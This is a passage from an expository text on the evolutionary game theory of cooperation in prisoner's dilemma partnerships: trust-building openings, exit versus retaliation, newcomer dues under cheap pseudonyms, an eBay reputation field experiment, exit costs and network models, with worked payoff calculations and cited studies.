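One solution is for every partnership to begin with a trust-building phase. In the simplest version, both partners defect in the first round and stay together anyway. From the second round on they cooperate, and each leaves if the other defects. In 1996, Ghosh and Ray studied partnerships that need a similar initial period of low payoffs, which can also come from playing for low stakes. In 2009, Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara analysed the version with mutual defection. Graser and colleagues explain that staying after the first round builds trust because it makes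 sense only for an agent that expects cooperation later.

In the running example, partnerships last five rounds on average if nobody chooses to leave. One round in five is therefore an opening round, which yields 0, and the other four yield 2 each. Agents who follow the rule average 1.6 a round.

A defect-and-run agent now has to wait through the opening round as well. With probability 0.8, the partnership survives into the second round, where the agent takes 3 and leaves. It earns an average of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 per partner and spends an average of 1.8 rounds with each, so it earns about 1.33 a round and no longer does better than it would by cooperating.

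To see when this works in general, compare the gain from cheating with the cost of starting again. Cheating a cooperative partner gains 1. The cheat then goes through another opening round and misses the 2 it would have earned by cooperating with its old partner. But the old partnership would have continued only with probability δ, so the expected loss is 2δ. If the benefit of cooperation is b and its cost is 1, cheating doesn't pay when

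δ(b − 1) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/(b − 1) = 0.5.

Graser and colleagues derive the same condition by adapting Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's result. They also check the other ways of breaking the rule. An agent that leaves after every opening round never earns anything. An agent that cooperates in the opening round loses 1, and its partner leaves. Waiting until a later round to cheat doesn't help either, because the comparison between cheating and cooperating is the same in every round after the first.

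Deterring defect-and-run lowers the average payoff from 2 to 1.6. Grim trigger between fixed partners causes no such loss, because the players never have to carry out the threat if it works. Izquierdo and Izquierdo point out that avoiding this loss is impossible when a cheat can escape punishment by leaving. New partners know nothing about each other, so honest agents have to go through the same low-payoff opening as everyone else.

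### How long should the opening last?

In the running example, one opening round doesn't deter defect-and-run if δ is below 0.5. More opening rounds can deter it, because a cheat then has to wait longer before it can exploit its next partner. The table shows the lowest δ at which each number of opening rounds works, and the average payoffs per round when δ is 0.8.

| Opening rounds | Lowest δ that deters cheating | Average for those who follow the rule | Average for defect-and-run |
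|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.28 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 1.02 | 0.52 |

As the opening gets longer, the lowest workable δ approaches 1/3, the threshold for grim trigger between fixed partners. Freedom to leave therefore barely narrows the range of δ that can sustain cooperation, but it can greatly reduce the payoff from cooperating. At a δ of 0.4, agents need two opening rounds and average only 0.32.

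The opening matters much less when partnerships are long. At a δ of 0.99, one opening round lowers payoffs so little that agents average 1.98. Izquierdo and Izquierdo prove that, with sufficiently long partnerships, a stable arrangement can bring the average payoff as close as one likes to that of full cooperation. But the same theorem covers every average payoff down to that of mutual defection, so a population could get stuck with a much longer opening than it needs.

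Evolution may shorten an opening period of defection that is longer than necessary. Suppose that δ is 0.8 and everybody defects for two rounds when one would be enough. Some agents might follow the same rule but also respond to early cooperation by cooperating. They earn the same as everyone else, so they can become common by chance. An agent that cooperates from the start then does better than those that wait, because it loses 1 in the first round but gains 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average from cooperation in the second.

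This doesn't work when the opening is only one round long. An agent that cooperates in that round still loses 1, but its partner would have cooperated in the second round anyway. Graser and colleagues therefore suggest that the shortest opening that deters cheating is, in one sense, the most stable.

Two strangers who could talk first might still agree to skip the opening. Each would gain 2, and neither would want to cheat, because a cheat would face an opening round with its next partner. But if every pair skipped the opening, a defector would lose nothing by leaving, and defect-and-run would be worthwhile again. Each pair benefits when the others start badly, so the arrangement is a public good that people may be reluctant to contribute to.

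### Should a cheated partner stay or leave?

After the opening, a cheated partner can stay and defect in retaliation for the rest of the partnership, or it can leave. In 2010, Luis Izquierdo, Segismundo Izquierdo and Fernando Vega-Redondo called leaving in response to a partner's behaviour "conditional dissociation". Graser and colleagues compare the two responses using the payoffs of the running example, with δ at 0.8. Both kinds of cooperator defect in the first round and cooperate from the second. They face partners that always defect and never leave.

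The table gives average payoffs per round, calculated from Graser and colleagues' formulas, for populations where all cooperators respond to cheating the same way.

| Share of defectors | Retaliators | Defectors among retaliators | Leavers | Defectors among leavers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.60 | 0.48 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.24 | 1.06 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

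When defectors are rare, retaliating punishes them much more harshly than leaving does. If the partner stays and retaliates, the defector gets a payoff of 3 once, then earns nothing until chance ends the partnership. A defector whose partner leaves will almost certainly find another cooperator to exploit.

Once defectors make up more than about 30% of the population, leavers have a bigger lead over defectors than retaliators do. Leavers stay with each other, but when a leaver meets a defector, both return to the matching pool. This makes defectors more common in the pool than in the population as long as they are a minority. If one agent in eight is a defector, about one in five agents in the pool is. In an evenly split population, defectors spend 74% of their rounds with other defectors, where they earn nothing.

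Graser and colleagues emphasise that this assortment holds down defectors' earnings. But in the running example, defectors earn more among leavers than among retaliators in every row of the table. Leaving works better at high shares because it helps cooperators more than it helps defectors, by moving cooperators from bad partnerships into good ones. Leavers therefore do better than defectors when they make up at least 5% of the population, while retaliators need 12.5%.

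When leavers and retaliators live in the same population, leaving is better unless defectors make up more than 10/11, or about 91%, of the agents in the matching pool. Both earn the same until a partner cheats them. The retaliator then earns 0 for as long as the partnership lasts, while the leaver finds a new partner. The leaver earns 8 on average over the new partnership if the partner is a cooperator, and loses 0.8 on average if the partner is another defector.

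So leaving can do better than retaliating even when defectors are rare, although it then punishes them less. To punish more harshly, a retaliator gives up its own chance of a better partner, and everyone else benefits. When defectors make up more than 91% of the population, retaliators do better than leavers, but both do worse than defectors. Graser and colleagues prove that this ordering holds for any benefit and continuation probability, so leaving does better than retaliating whenever cooperation is spreading.

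### What evolves when agents can leave

These comparisons involve a few strategies chosen in advance, but the simulations that produced 42% more cooperation with exit than without allowed many more strategies. Graser and colleagues represented each strategy as a finite automaton, a simple machine whose current state determines whether it cooperates, defects or leaves. The partner's move then determines the next state. The rule with one opening round needs three states, one for each action. Random mutations can add, remove or alter states, so almost any strategy can eventually appear.

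Each population had 100 agents, and those with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied. Graser and colleagues varied the benefit of cooperation from 1 to 6 times its cost and δ from 0.01 to 0.95, which gave about 2,400 combinations. The 42% figure compares the averages across all combinations with and without the option to leave. Even with that option, no combination had average cooperation above 78.5%.

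Cooperation stayed below that level because no cooperative population lasted forever. As with records and code, agents that never punish can spread by chance until defectors can take over. Punishing by leaving slows this process if defectors appear while some agents still punish. The leavers then pair up with other cooperators, and selection removes more of the agents that can't protect themselves.

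Exit also helps populations recover from universal defection. Where everyone defects, an agent that leaves after every round earns 0 like everyone else, so this habit can spread by chance too. Once it has, staying with a partner becomes a signal. A new kind of agent can defect in the first round and cooperate afterwards if its partner stays. It loses nothing to partners who leave, and earns 2 a round with its own kind. This escape from defection works at any δ, whereas fixed partners can escape only if δ is high enough. In the simulations, populations with exit spent less time in universal defection on average.

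The agents in these simulations never make mistakes. If they did, a single accidental defection would end a good partnership between two leavers and send both through another opening round.

### Changing names instead of partners

If agents could see each other's records, they wouldn't need to treat every new partner as a possible cheat. But an agent that can change its name can shed its record and defect again on partners who know nothing about its past.

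*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who told an online support group that she had an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the members found out she was lying, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse. When that group banished her, she moved to another. When last heard of, she was claiming to be dying of AIDS.

In one model, players of a prisoner's dilemma get a new partner every round and can look up everything that has happened under that partner's name. After each round, some players leave for good and newcomers replace them. If names are permanent, players can cooperate with newcomers and punish cheats by defecting against them in the next round. If new names are free, a cheat can register again and be trusted as a newcomer.

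In theory, the whole community could deter this by defecting forever as soon as anyone cheats, but that is as fragile as Kandori's contagion. Defecting for only a few rounds wouldn't help much, because in a large community somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, so the punishment would hardly ever stop.

In Friedman and Resnick's alternative, newcomers pay dues by cooperating when they meet a veteran with a good record, while the veteran defects. Newcomers cooperate with each other, and so do veterans. Anyone who breaks these rules meets only defection until it takes a new name, and then it has to pay dues again. The record has to show that the veteran's partner was a newcomer, since collecting dues would otherwise look like cheating.

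Veterans don't need to collect dues every time. In the model, a random signal that everyone can see determines when they do. Suppose each player in the running example has a 0.8 chance of staying for another round, so a fifth of the players are newcomers. Let q be the probability that veterans collect dues.

A newcomer meets a veteran 80% of the time. If the veteran collects dues, the newcomer loses 1 instead of earning 2, so being new costs it 0.8 × 3q = 2.4q on average. A veteran meets a newcomer 20% of the time and earns 3 instead of 2 when it collects, which is worth 0.2q. A player who changes its name therefore gives up 2.6q in the next round. Cheating gains 1 now and leads to this loss with probability 0.8, so cheating doesn't pay when

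0.8 × 2.6q ≥ 1, or q ≥ 0.48.

Dues and trust-building both deter cheating by making players lose something when they start again. In both cases, a cheat gains 1 and has a 0.8 chance of suffering that loss, so the loss has to be at least 1.25. Friedman and Resnick compare a player who changes its name to one who breaks off a partnership. But ending a partnership forces the victim to start again too, while under dues a cheated veteran keeps its good name.

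Dues also waste less than mutual defection, because the veteran gains part of what the newcomer loses, whereas nobody gains when both defect. If veterans collect dues just often enough to deter cheating, players average about 1.85 a round. New partners could also use a random signal to skip defection in some of their opening rounds, but they would still need to defect in 62.5% of them, and would average 1.75.

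Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with rare mistakes, no other equilibrium does much better than dues. Veterans have to expect noticeably higher payoffs than newcomers, or they would cheat and return under new names. Dues create this difference most efficiently, by transferring payoffs from newcomers to veterans. Some distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable where new names are free, although most newcomers have done nothing wrong.

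Dues can take many forms. Friedman and Resnick cite the sociologist Peter Kollock's account of people who traded cards for the game Magic over the internet. The trader without a reputation had to send a card first and hope the established trader would send one back. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to a known buyer at once.

Distrust can also drive honest people away. Friedman and Resnick describe a support group for parents of premature babies, with about 400 members. The group discovered that a girl who said she was 15 had been deceiving it for months. Many parents stopped posting, and the group began checking that members really had premature babies. The suspicion put off some newcomers.

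### Charging for a name, or allowing only one

A community could instead charge a fee for each new name. Somebody receives the money, so it isn't wasted, and newcomers who have paid can be trusted from the start. But the same fee matters much less to a rich player than to a poor one.

In Friedman and Resnick's example, players stay for ten rounds on average and earn 1 a round by cooperating. Rich players care a hundredth as much about money as poor players do. A registration fee would have to be about 111 to stop a rich player from cheating to gain 1 and then registering again. A poor player can expect to earn only 10 altogether, so it would never join.

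Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person only one special name per community, which they call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. People can still take ordinary names, but everyone defects against those who use them. Using the special name commits a person to keeping their record, so newcomers who have one don't need to accept poor treatment before others cooperate with them.

An intermediary can limit each person to one certified name without the community learning who is behind it. Friedman and Resnick explain the method with an envelope lined with carbon paper. A person writes a new name on a letter, seals it inside and signs the envelope with their real name. The intermediary checks that the person hasn't had a certified name before and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies that signature onto the letter. The person then opens the envelope and has a certified name that the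 intermediary has never seen. Cryptography can do the same with electronic messages. The intermediary might still guess who is behind a name that appears just after somebody has requested one, so people may need to wait before using theirs. Above all, the intermediary must be able to tell reliably whether two requests come from the same person.

### What a new name costs on eBay

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured how much less a seller earns under a new name. Buyers on eBay normally paid before the seller sent anything, so they had to decide whether to trust the seller. Sellers could register again at any time, but they started with a score of zero and had a sunglasses icon beside their name for the first 30 days.

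Earlier studies that compared sellers with different ratings found mixed results, which are hard to interpret because experienced sellers may also write better descriptions, answer questions faster or have better goods. To avoid this problem, Resnick and Zeckhauser worked with John Swanson, a dealer in vintage postcards whose rating was above 2,000. He sold similar lots of postcards under his own name and seven new ones, and gave buyers the same service each time.

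Swanson matched the lots in pairs, and a random device determined which lot in each pair he sold under his established name. The two lots went on sale in different weeks, with the same starting price and different page designs, so that buyers wouldn't notice the experiment. The analysis covered 198 pairs.

The established name sold 63% of its lots and the new names 56%. Taking the unsold lots into account, Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay the established seller 8.1% more. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to almost 19%. It is only just statistically significant in a test that assumes any difference would favour the established name. A simpler test, which counts how often each name did better, also favours the established one.

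Friedman and Resnick's theory predicts this, although eBay's buyers did not need to agree on a rule for treating newcomers. Each buyer who worries about an unknown seller bids a little less, and the lower bids act as dues. These dues may be too small to deter fraud, however. A seller who takes a payment and sends nothing gains up to the full price of the item. At 8.1% a sale, a seller who starts again under a new name would lose that much only after about twelve sales of the same value, and would be gaining ratings in the meantime. eBay also pursued cases of fraud.

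A second experiment tested whether a few bad ratings made a new name less valuable. The researchers bought lots from three of Swanson's new names and left one or two negative comments on each, saying the goods were not as described or were in worse condition. Swanson then sold 35 more matched pairs of lots, one in each pair under a name with negative comments and the other under a name without any. The comments had no detectable effect on what buyers would pay.

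With only 35 pairs, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, buyers had good reason to care about these comments. In earlier eBay data on sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.7% of sales led to a neutral or negative rating when the seller had no earlier ones, compared with 2.5% when the seller already had one. If buyers do overlook a complaint or two, a fairly new seller who has cheated somebody doesn't even need to change names.

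## Which mechanism works when agents cannot easily leave?

A trust-building phase deters defect-and-run by making it harder to start again with a new partner. A scarcity of partners also makes starting again harder, which might hurt cheats, but it can keep people with partners who cheat them.

Limited exit can mean either that victims can't refuse or leave a cheat, or that agents who have separated can't find new partners. Exclusion stops working if victims can't get away, but works better if cheats can't find new partners.

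Suppose that in the running example only chance can end a partnership, after five rounds on average, and everybody then waits w rounds for the next partner. Defectors and cooperators both play in an average of five out of every 5 + w rounds. A defector whose partners go on cooperating earns 15 per partnership, and a cooperator earns 10. A longer wait lowers their average earnings per round in the same proportion, so the defector stays ahead however long the wait is. But partners can still retaliate, and if they all defect from the second round on, the defector earns 3 per partnership instead of 15.

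### How long must a cheat wait for its next victim?

If victims can leave, a defector gets only one profitable round from each partner. Suppose agents wait w rounds between partners and earn nothing while waiting. Cooperators then average 10/(5 + w) per round and a lone roving defector averages 3/(1 + w), so exclusion deters cheating once the wait reaches 5/7 of a round.

At that wait, defectors and cooperators both average 1.75 a round. A defector earns 3 a game instead of 2, but plays in only 58% of rounds, compared with 87.5% for cooperators. With no wait, defecting earns more than cooperating, and agents can become what *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2024) calls "serial defectors".

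If agents earn v for each round they spend waiting, the condition becomes

(10 + vw)/(5 + w) ≥ (3 + vw)/(1 + w).

More generally, if cooperative partnerships last L rounds on average, the wait must be at least

w = L/(L(2 − v) − (3 − v)),

provided that the bottom of the fraction is positive. If it isn't, no wait is long enough. The table gives the shortest wait that deters cheating.

| Average length of a cooperative partnership | Outside option 0 | Outside option 1 | Outside option 1.5 |
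|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 2 | None works | None works |
| 5 rounds | 0.71 | 1.67 | 5 |
| 20 rounds | 0.54 | 1.11 | 2.35 |

Longer partnerships help because cooperators search less often, while a roving defector has to search after every round. A good outside option weakens exclusion by making searching less unpleasant. With five-round partnerships, exclusion fails altogether once agents can earn 1.75 a round on their own, even though they would earn 2 by cooperating.

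The wait for a new partner also lowers cooperators' earnings. If it takes five rounds to find a partner and the outside option is 0, cooperators average 1 a round and the defector 0.5. Everyone would be better off with a shorter wait, as long as it stayed above 5/7 of a round.

### What can work in each setting

The table compares the mechanisms and gives their thresholds for the running example. It assumes that agents can read each other's code and trust that the code they read is the code that runs.

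| Setting | Retaliation | Records | Code | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed pairs** | Works if δ is at least 1/3 | Add nothing | Works, even in a single game | Impossible |
| **Forced rematching** | Works only in small groups | Work if the next partner has at least a 42% chance of seeing a defection | Works | Impossible |
| **New partners slow to find** | Weak, because the cheat can leave | Help, but may not be necessary | Works | Works if the wait is at least 5/7 of a round |
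| **Leaving costs a fee** | Works if the fee keeps the cheat from leaving | Work if later partners see them | Works | Works if victims will pay the fee and cheats must pay it too |
| **Only one side can leave** | Weak against the side that can leave | Work if outside partners see them | Works | Available only to the side that can leave |
| **Few partners** | Works if the same agents meet again soon | Work | Works | Works once a cheat runs out of partners |
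| **Shared goods** | Hurts everyone in the group | Work only through other dealings | Works if everyone's program is readable | Impossible, but cooperators can leave together |

Fixed pairs are the simplest setting. Each player has seen everything its partner has done, so a record adds no information, and a player that cheats cannot escape retaliation.

### When one side can leave

Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda (2009), in *Cooperation in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Outside Options*, show how much cooperation in fixed pairs depends on the players being unable to leave. In their basic model, two players meet repeatedly, but one of them can leave for good after any round and collect an outside option in every later round. Their examples are a buyer who can walk away from a seller and a worker who can quit a firm.

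Let δ be the chance that there is another round at all, whether the buyer spends it with the seller or elsewhere. A buyer who cheats gets 3 now and can then leave to earn v a round. Cooperation is at least as good when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δv/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/(3 − v).

An outside option of 1 raises the required δ from 1/3 to 1/2, and one of 1.75 raises it to 0.8. This is why no wait could deter cheats in the waiting model when the outside option was above 1.75. A buyer who never finds another seller is like an agent who waits forever.

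The seller can't leave and earns nothing once the buyer has gone, so it has reason to cooperate whenever δ is at least 1/3. It is harder to keep a player cooperating when that player has an outside option. If both can leave, both must be patient enough, so the one with the better outside option determines whether cooperation survives. But if both must agree to end the relationship, neither can escape retaliation, and they can sustain anything that a fixed pair could.

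These results assume that the outside option never changes. Suppose instead that the buyer knows an offer above 1.75 will arrive in round ten. The buyer will leave then, so neither player has a reason to cooperate in that round, and by the same reasoning neither has a reason to cooperate in any earlier round.

Uncertainty can prevent this, and can even make cooperation easier than a steady outside option would. Suppose δ is 0.8 and the buyer can always get 1.8 a round elsewhere. Cooperating forever is worth 10, while cheating and leaving is worth 3 + 0.8 × 5 × 1.8 = 10.2, so the buyer cheats. Now suppose that after each round the buyer gets an offer of either 2.1 or 1.5 a round, with equal probability. The average is still 1.8, but cooperating until the better offer arrives is worth about 10.33. Cheating and taking the first offer is still worth 10.2. Cheating and holding out for the better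 offer is worth only 10, because the buyer earns 0 a round from mutual defection while it waits.

An uncertain offer is worth more to a buyer who has cooperated, because that buyer can turn down poor offers. But the effect is limited. In this example the buyer leaves after less than two rounds on average. When the two offers are equally likely, uncertainty lowers the required δ only if the average offer is above 1.5 in the running example, and it never lowers δ below 2/3. Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda find a larger benefit when very good offers are rare, as they may be for workers. Cooperation then lasts much longer, and the required δ can fall almost to the level for fixed pairs.

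### When every round brings a new partner

Under forced rematching, a defector always gets another game, so other agents cannot exclude it. In a large population, only inspecting records or code can then deter defection.

Records are harder to use when chance assigns agents their partners. In *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, the biologist Gilbert Roberts compares image scoring, in which agents raise their scores by helping others, with and without partner choice. Cooperation rose and collapsed in cycles when partners were assigned by chance. When agents could choose whom in their group to help, cooperation was almost as high as possible. Refusing to help a defector lowers an agent's own score, but an agent that can choose avoids this by helping somebody else.

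In a small group, agents may not need a shared record, because they soon meet the same partners again. Suppose n agents change partners at random each round, with a 0.8 chance of another round, and that each one permanently defects on anyone who has cheated it. Cheating a partner gains 1. The cheat can expect to meet that partner 4/(n − 1) more times, and loses 2 each time because they no longer cooperate. Cheating doesn't pay when

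2 × 4/(n − 1) ≥ 1, or n ≤ 9.

With a 0.99 chance of another round, this would work in groups of up to 199.

Phelps (2016), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups*, criticizes most models of reputation for assuming that groups are very large. In his model, some agents respond to their own experience and others to a public image score, and both kinds survive together in groups of intermediate size. Phelps notes that an agent has little reason to build a reputation if most of the others judge it only by how it has treated them. He gives climate negotiations between a few countries as an example of cooperation in a small group, and countries can hardly replace one another with new partners.

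### When leaving costs the victim

Leaving may be possible but expensive, because of a penalty in a contract, say, or the cost of moving house. Let k be the cost of leaving, and suppose that a share h of the available partners cooperate and the rest always defect. An agent that stays with cheats and retaliates earns an average of 10 from a cooperative partner and −1 from a defector. With partnerships of five rounds and a wait of w, it averages

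(10h − (1 − h))/(5 + w) = (11h − 1)/(5 + w)

per round. Leaving a cheat saves an average of five rounds in which the agent would have earned nothing, so it is worthwhile when

k < 5(11h − 1)/(5 + w).

If the wait is one round and nearly everyone cooperates, a victim should accept an exit penalty of up to about 8.3. The limit falls to 3.75 if half the population cooperates, and to about 1.5 if only a quarter of the available partners do. If fewer than one in eleven cooperate, leaving isn't worthwhile even without a penalty.

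Having to wait for a new partner is never enough by itself to make staying with a cheat better than leaving. A victim who stays earns nothing, just as they would while waiting, and will still have to wait when the partnership eventually ends. So a scarcity of partners can deter cheats without trapping their victims, as long as being alone is no worse than mutual defection.

The effect of an exit fee depends heavily on who pays it. If only the agent that leaves has to pay, a cheat can stay until its victim leaves, and the victim pays the whole fee. If both must pay whenever either leaves, a fee of 1.25 deters roving defectors even when there is no wait, because a cheat gains 1 and has a 0.8 chance of incurring the fee. Victims would still pay 1.25 to leave if more than about a fifth of the available partners were cooperators.

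Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, find that the option to end an association helps cooperation if the payoff for living alone is neither too high nor too low. This fits the calculations above. If living alone were worse than mutual defection, a victim with no prospect of a new partner would stay, and if it were nearly as good as cooperating, a defector would lose little by leaving. For some payoffs in their model, defectors and conditional cooperators can coexist in a stable mixture.

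People may also stop looking before they find a good partner. *Core-Periphery Segregation in Evolving Prisoner's Dilemma Networks* (2011) considers players who can propose and cut links with others. If many players cooperate and drop defectors, roving defectors may find few chances to exploit anyone. If there are too few cooperators, a player has to meet many defectors to find them, and might settle for a few mediocre partnerships instead. A pessimist might defect even in those, though they would rather cooperate with someone they trusted.

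Retaliation matters more when it is hard to find a new partner, and people seem to adjust their behavior accordingly. In *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection are calibrated by estimates of how easily others can switch partners*, participants punished less and reciprocated more when they thought other people had many opportunities to form new relationships. Given the choice, participants left partners who had punished them and stayed with those who had reciprocated.

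### When there are few partners to choose from

In a small population, a roving defector can run out of victims even if it never has to wait for the next one. Suppose everyone remembers who cheated them and never deals with that agent again. In a group of ten, a defector can take 3 from each of the other nine, for a total of 27, and then has nobody left to cheat. A cooperator earning 2 a round overtakes it in round 14. In a group of 1,000, the defector can earn 2,997, and the cooperator doesn't overtake it until round 1,499. Exclusion without shared information can therefore work well in small groups but be far too slow in large ones.

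In *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues simulated 30 agents that could choose and refuse partners. Two agents that cooperated scored 3 each, and two that defected scored 1 each. If only one defected, it scored 5 and its partner scored 0. Each agent kept an estimate of the score it could expect from playing each other agent, starting at 3. After each game, the new estimate was 70% of the old one plus 30% of the latest score. In every round, each agent made an offer to the agent it rated highest and refused offers from any agent it rated below 1.6.

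Under these rules, an agent forgave a new partner for cheating it once, though this lowered its estimate for that partner to 2.1. Being cheated twice in a row lowered the estimate to 1.47 and ended the relationship. An agent got 1 when somebody refused its offer, and 1.6 for a round in which it found nobody acceptable. Ashlock and colleagues scored agents by average payoff rather than total earnings, and agents with higher averages left more offspring. The average included refusals and rounds spent alone, so isolation still hurt defectors.

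Most populations became almost fully cooperative. In nearly all the others, agents defected about once against each partner and cooperated from then on. When agents were paired at random, more populations got stuck at lower levels of cooperation.

Being able to choose partners also helped some agents find victims. In one common pattern, agents that Ashlock and colleagues called "Bobs" defected once on each new partner and then cooperated. If a mutation produced a "Raquel", which always cooperated, every Bob gained 5 from defecting on her once and then preferred her to other Bobs. Raquel kept cooperating with them, played a great many games and had the most offspring. But as Raquels became more common, each Bob found more of them to exploit, until the Bobs did better and the Raquels almost disappeared.

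A different problem arose when agents received 2.75 for a refused offer, nearly as much as for mutual cooperation. Many populations ended up with every agent living alone. The agents defected on each other four times and then stopped playing. If a cooperator appeared, the others cheated it and then received 2.75 each time it refused them, so it soon died out. Ashlock and colleagues called these isolated agents wallflowers. They also appeared when living alone earned nearly as much as cooperating, or when agents would not forgive a single defection.

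Evolution did not reliably prevent this. When agents could inherit different levels of tolerance, the minimum estimate they would accept settled at an average of about 2.1, roughly the level at which a single defection ends a relationship. These populations generally earned less than those with a fixed minimum of 1.6, partly because some became wallflowers.

When Ashlock and colleagues doubled the population to 60 in two settings where unforgiving agents had become wallflowers, no wallflower populations appeared. They had predicted this, because a larger starting population is more likely to contain at least two cooperators, who can find each other. A small population makes it easier to isolate a defector but may also leave a cooperator with nobody to cooperate with. These simulations used small samples and a particular way of selecting parents, so the exact thresholds may not carry over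 to other models.

### When agents can stop playing but cannot move

Agents on a network deal only with their neighbours. They may be able to stop playing but unable to replace a bad neighbour. *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* studies this situation with a game in which two cooperators get 1 each, a defector gets up to 2 from a cooperator, and agents that exit get a fixed payoff below 1. All other payoffs are 0.

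When any agent can meet any other, but agents play only once and know nothing about each other, they all end up exiting. Cooperation also needs either repeated games or reputations. For example, if a defector gets a payoff of 1.4 from a cooperator, universal cooperation is stable when the game has less than a 71% chance of ending after each round, or when agents have more than a 29% chance of knowing a partner's reputation.

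The outcome was different when each agent had four neighbours on a grid and tended to copy those who did better. With the same temptation of 1.4, defectors took over if the exit payoff was zero. If it was above zero and up to about 0.49, all three types survived, because cooperators displaced exiters, exiters displaced defectors and defectors displaced cooperators. Cooperators took over only in a narrow range around 0.5, and above 0.52 everyone exited. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) describes the same cycle for exit payoffs between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

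Rewiring the grid at random made the cycles much larger. With exit payoffs of 0.30 to 0.35, the cycles were large enough to wipe out the exiters, and defectors then took over. On networks where a few agents had many neighbours, those agents mostly cooperated, while agents with few neighbours switched between defecting and exiting.

The networks alone don't explain this, because the cooperators' strategies also differed. In the mixed populations where exit led to full cooperation, cooperators could retaliate or recognise defectors by reputation, whereas on the networks they cooperated with everybody. Without retaliation or reputations, the mixed population lost all its cooperators, while some survived on the grid. Exiters also refuse to play with anyone, including cooperators, so exiting in this model isn't the same as excluding defectors. The cooperators on the grid lack a way to treat a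 defecting neighbour differently from a cooperative one.

### When nobody can be shut out

Some goods benefit everyone in a group, including people who contribute nothing. Suppose four people each have one unit of money, and each unit they contribute pays 0.5 to every member. If all four contribute, everyone ends up with 2. If one keeps their money, that person ends up with 2.5 and the others with 1.5. If another member then stops contributing in retaliation, the free-rider loses 0.5, but so does each of the two people still contributing.

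The whole group could threaten to stop contributing forever if any member stops. This would deter free-riding if δ is at least 1/3, but everyone would then lose the shared good because of one habitual free-rider. With records, the group can avoid this only if members also deal with each other in other ways, so that they can withhold private help from a free-rider and keep contributing to the shared good.

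Code can make each person's contribution decisive. If four programs each contribute only when they can tell that the other three will, everybody gets 2. If someone submits a free-riding program, nobody contributes and that person gets only 1. But an unreadable program has the same effect, even if it would have contributed. Programs that required only three contributors would avoid this problem, but the fourth member could then free-ride and get 2.5.

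Cooperators who can't throw anyone out may still be able to leave. *Is cooperation viable in mobile organisms?* simulates agents that follow a simple "Walk Away" rule, staying in groups with high returns and leaving groups with low ones. They don't have to work out who is free-riding. Cooperators had the advantage when agents had little tolerance for low returns. Leaving requires somewhere else to go, which a group may not have if the shared good is a fishery or the climate.

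The economist Justin Yifu Lin proposed in 1990 that farmers' loss of the right to leave their collectives had contributed to the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962, because it removed one of the restraints on free-riding. *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* recounts that the government had made everyone in the countryside join communes that shared tools, seed, animals and kitchens. Other economists have disputed Lin's explanation. The paper's model supports the general idea that exit can protect cooperation, but it is far too abstract to show what caused the famine.

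### Do records also fail when victims are trapped?

Exclusion fails when victims are trapped, but records can still work. This may seem inconsistent, because knowing that a partner cheats doesn't help someone who can neither leave nor retaliate. For example, a tenant who has read a hundred complaints about the only landlord in town still has to pay the rent.

Under forced rematching, agents other than the victim can punish a cheat. The cheat loses because its next partner sees the record and defects. That partner only needs to be able to withhold cooperation, not to leave. When exclusion is based on personal experience, other agents can't respond on the victim's behalf because they don't know there is anyone to avoid.

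Some later partners may be trapped as well, however. Suppose only a share f of them are free to withhold cooperation. The condition for records then becomes

δqfb ≥ c, or qf ≥ 0.42.

For records to deter defection, at least 42% of a defector's later partners must be free to respond, even if everyone sees every defection. If 60% are free, each of them must have at least a 69% chance of seeing the defection. Defectors who can choose their partners will look for those who are not free to respond, which lowers f, the share who are free, for exactly the agents that records are supposed to deter.

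Records can't sustain cooperation if nobody can ever withhold anything from a cheat. Reading the cheat's code doesn't help either, since a program has no reason to cooperate with a partner that must cooperate whatever the program does.

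## What do people do when given records, exit or both?

In theory, patient players can keep cooperating in fixed pairs, under forced rematching or with freedom to leave. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium under each of these rules, so we can't tell from theory how often people will cooperate. Experimenters have tried to find out by having people play the same game under different rules.

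### One game under three matching rules

Honhon and Hyndman (2020), in *Flexibility and Reputation in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, tested records and exit together. Two subjects got 40 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other got 12. After each round, the game had a 90% chance of continuing.

Under random matching, everybody got a new partner each round. Under fixed matching, pairs stayed together until the game ended. Under flexible matching, either partner could end the pairing, and the computer then randomly paired the people who were free. Subjects played several games in a row, with new partners each time.

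Honhon and Hyndman tried each rule without a score and with two kinds of score. The objective score showed how often a subject had cooperated, and the subjective score was based on partners' ratings of the subject.

Cooperation is possible in theory under all three rules. In fixed pairs, grim trigger can sustain it if the continuation probability is at least (50 − 40)/(50 − 25) = 0.4. Under flexible matching, opening each new partnership with one round of mutual defection would deter defect-and-run. A cheat gains 10 points but then has a 90% chance of losing 15 in another opening round, an expected loss of 13.5.

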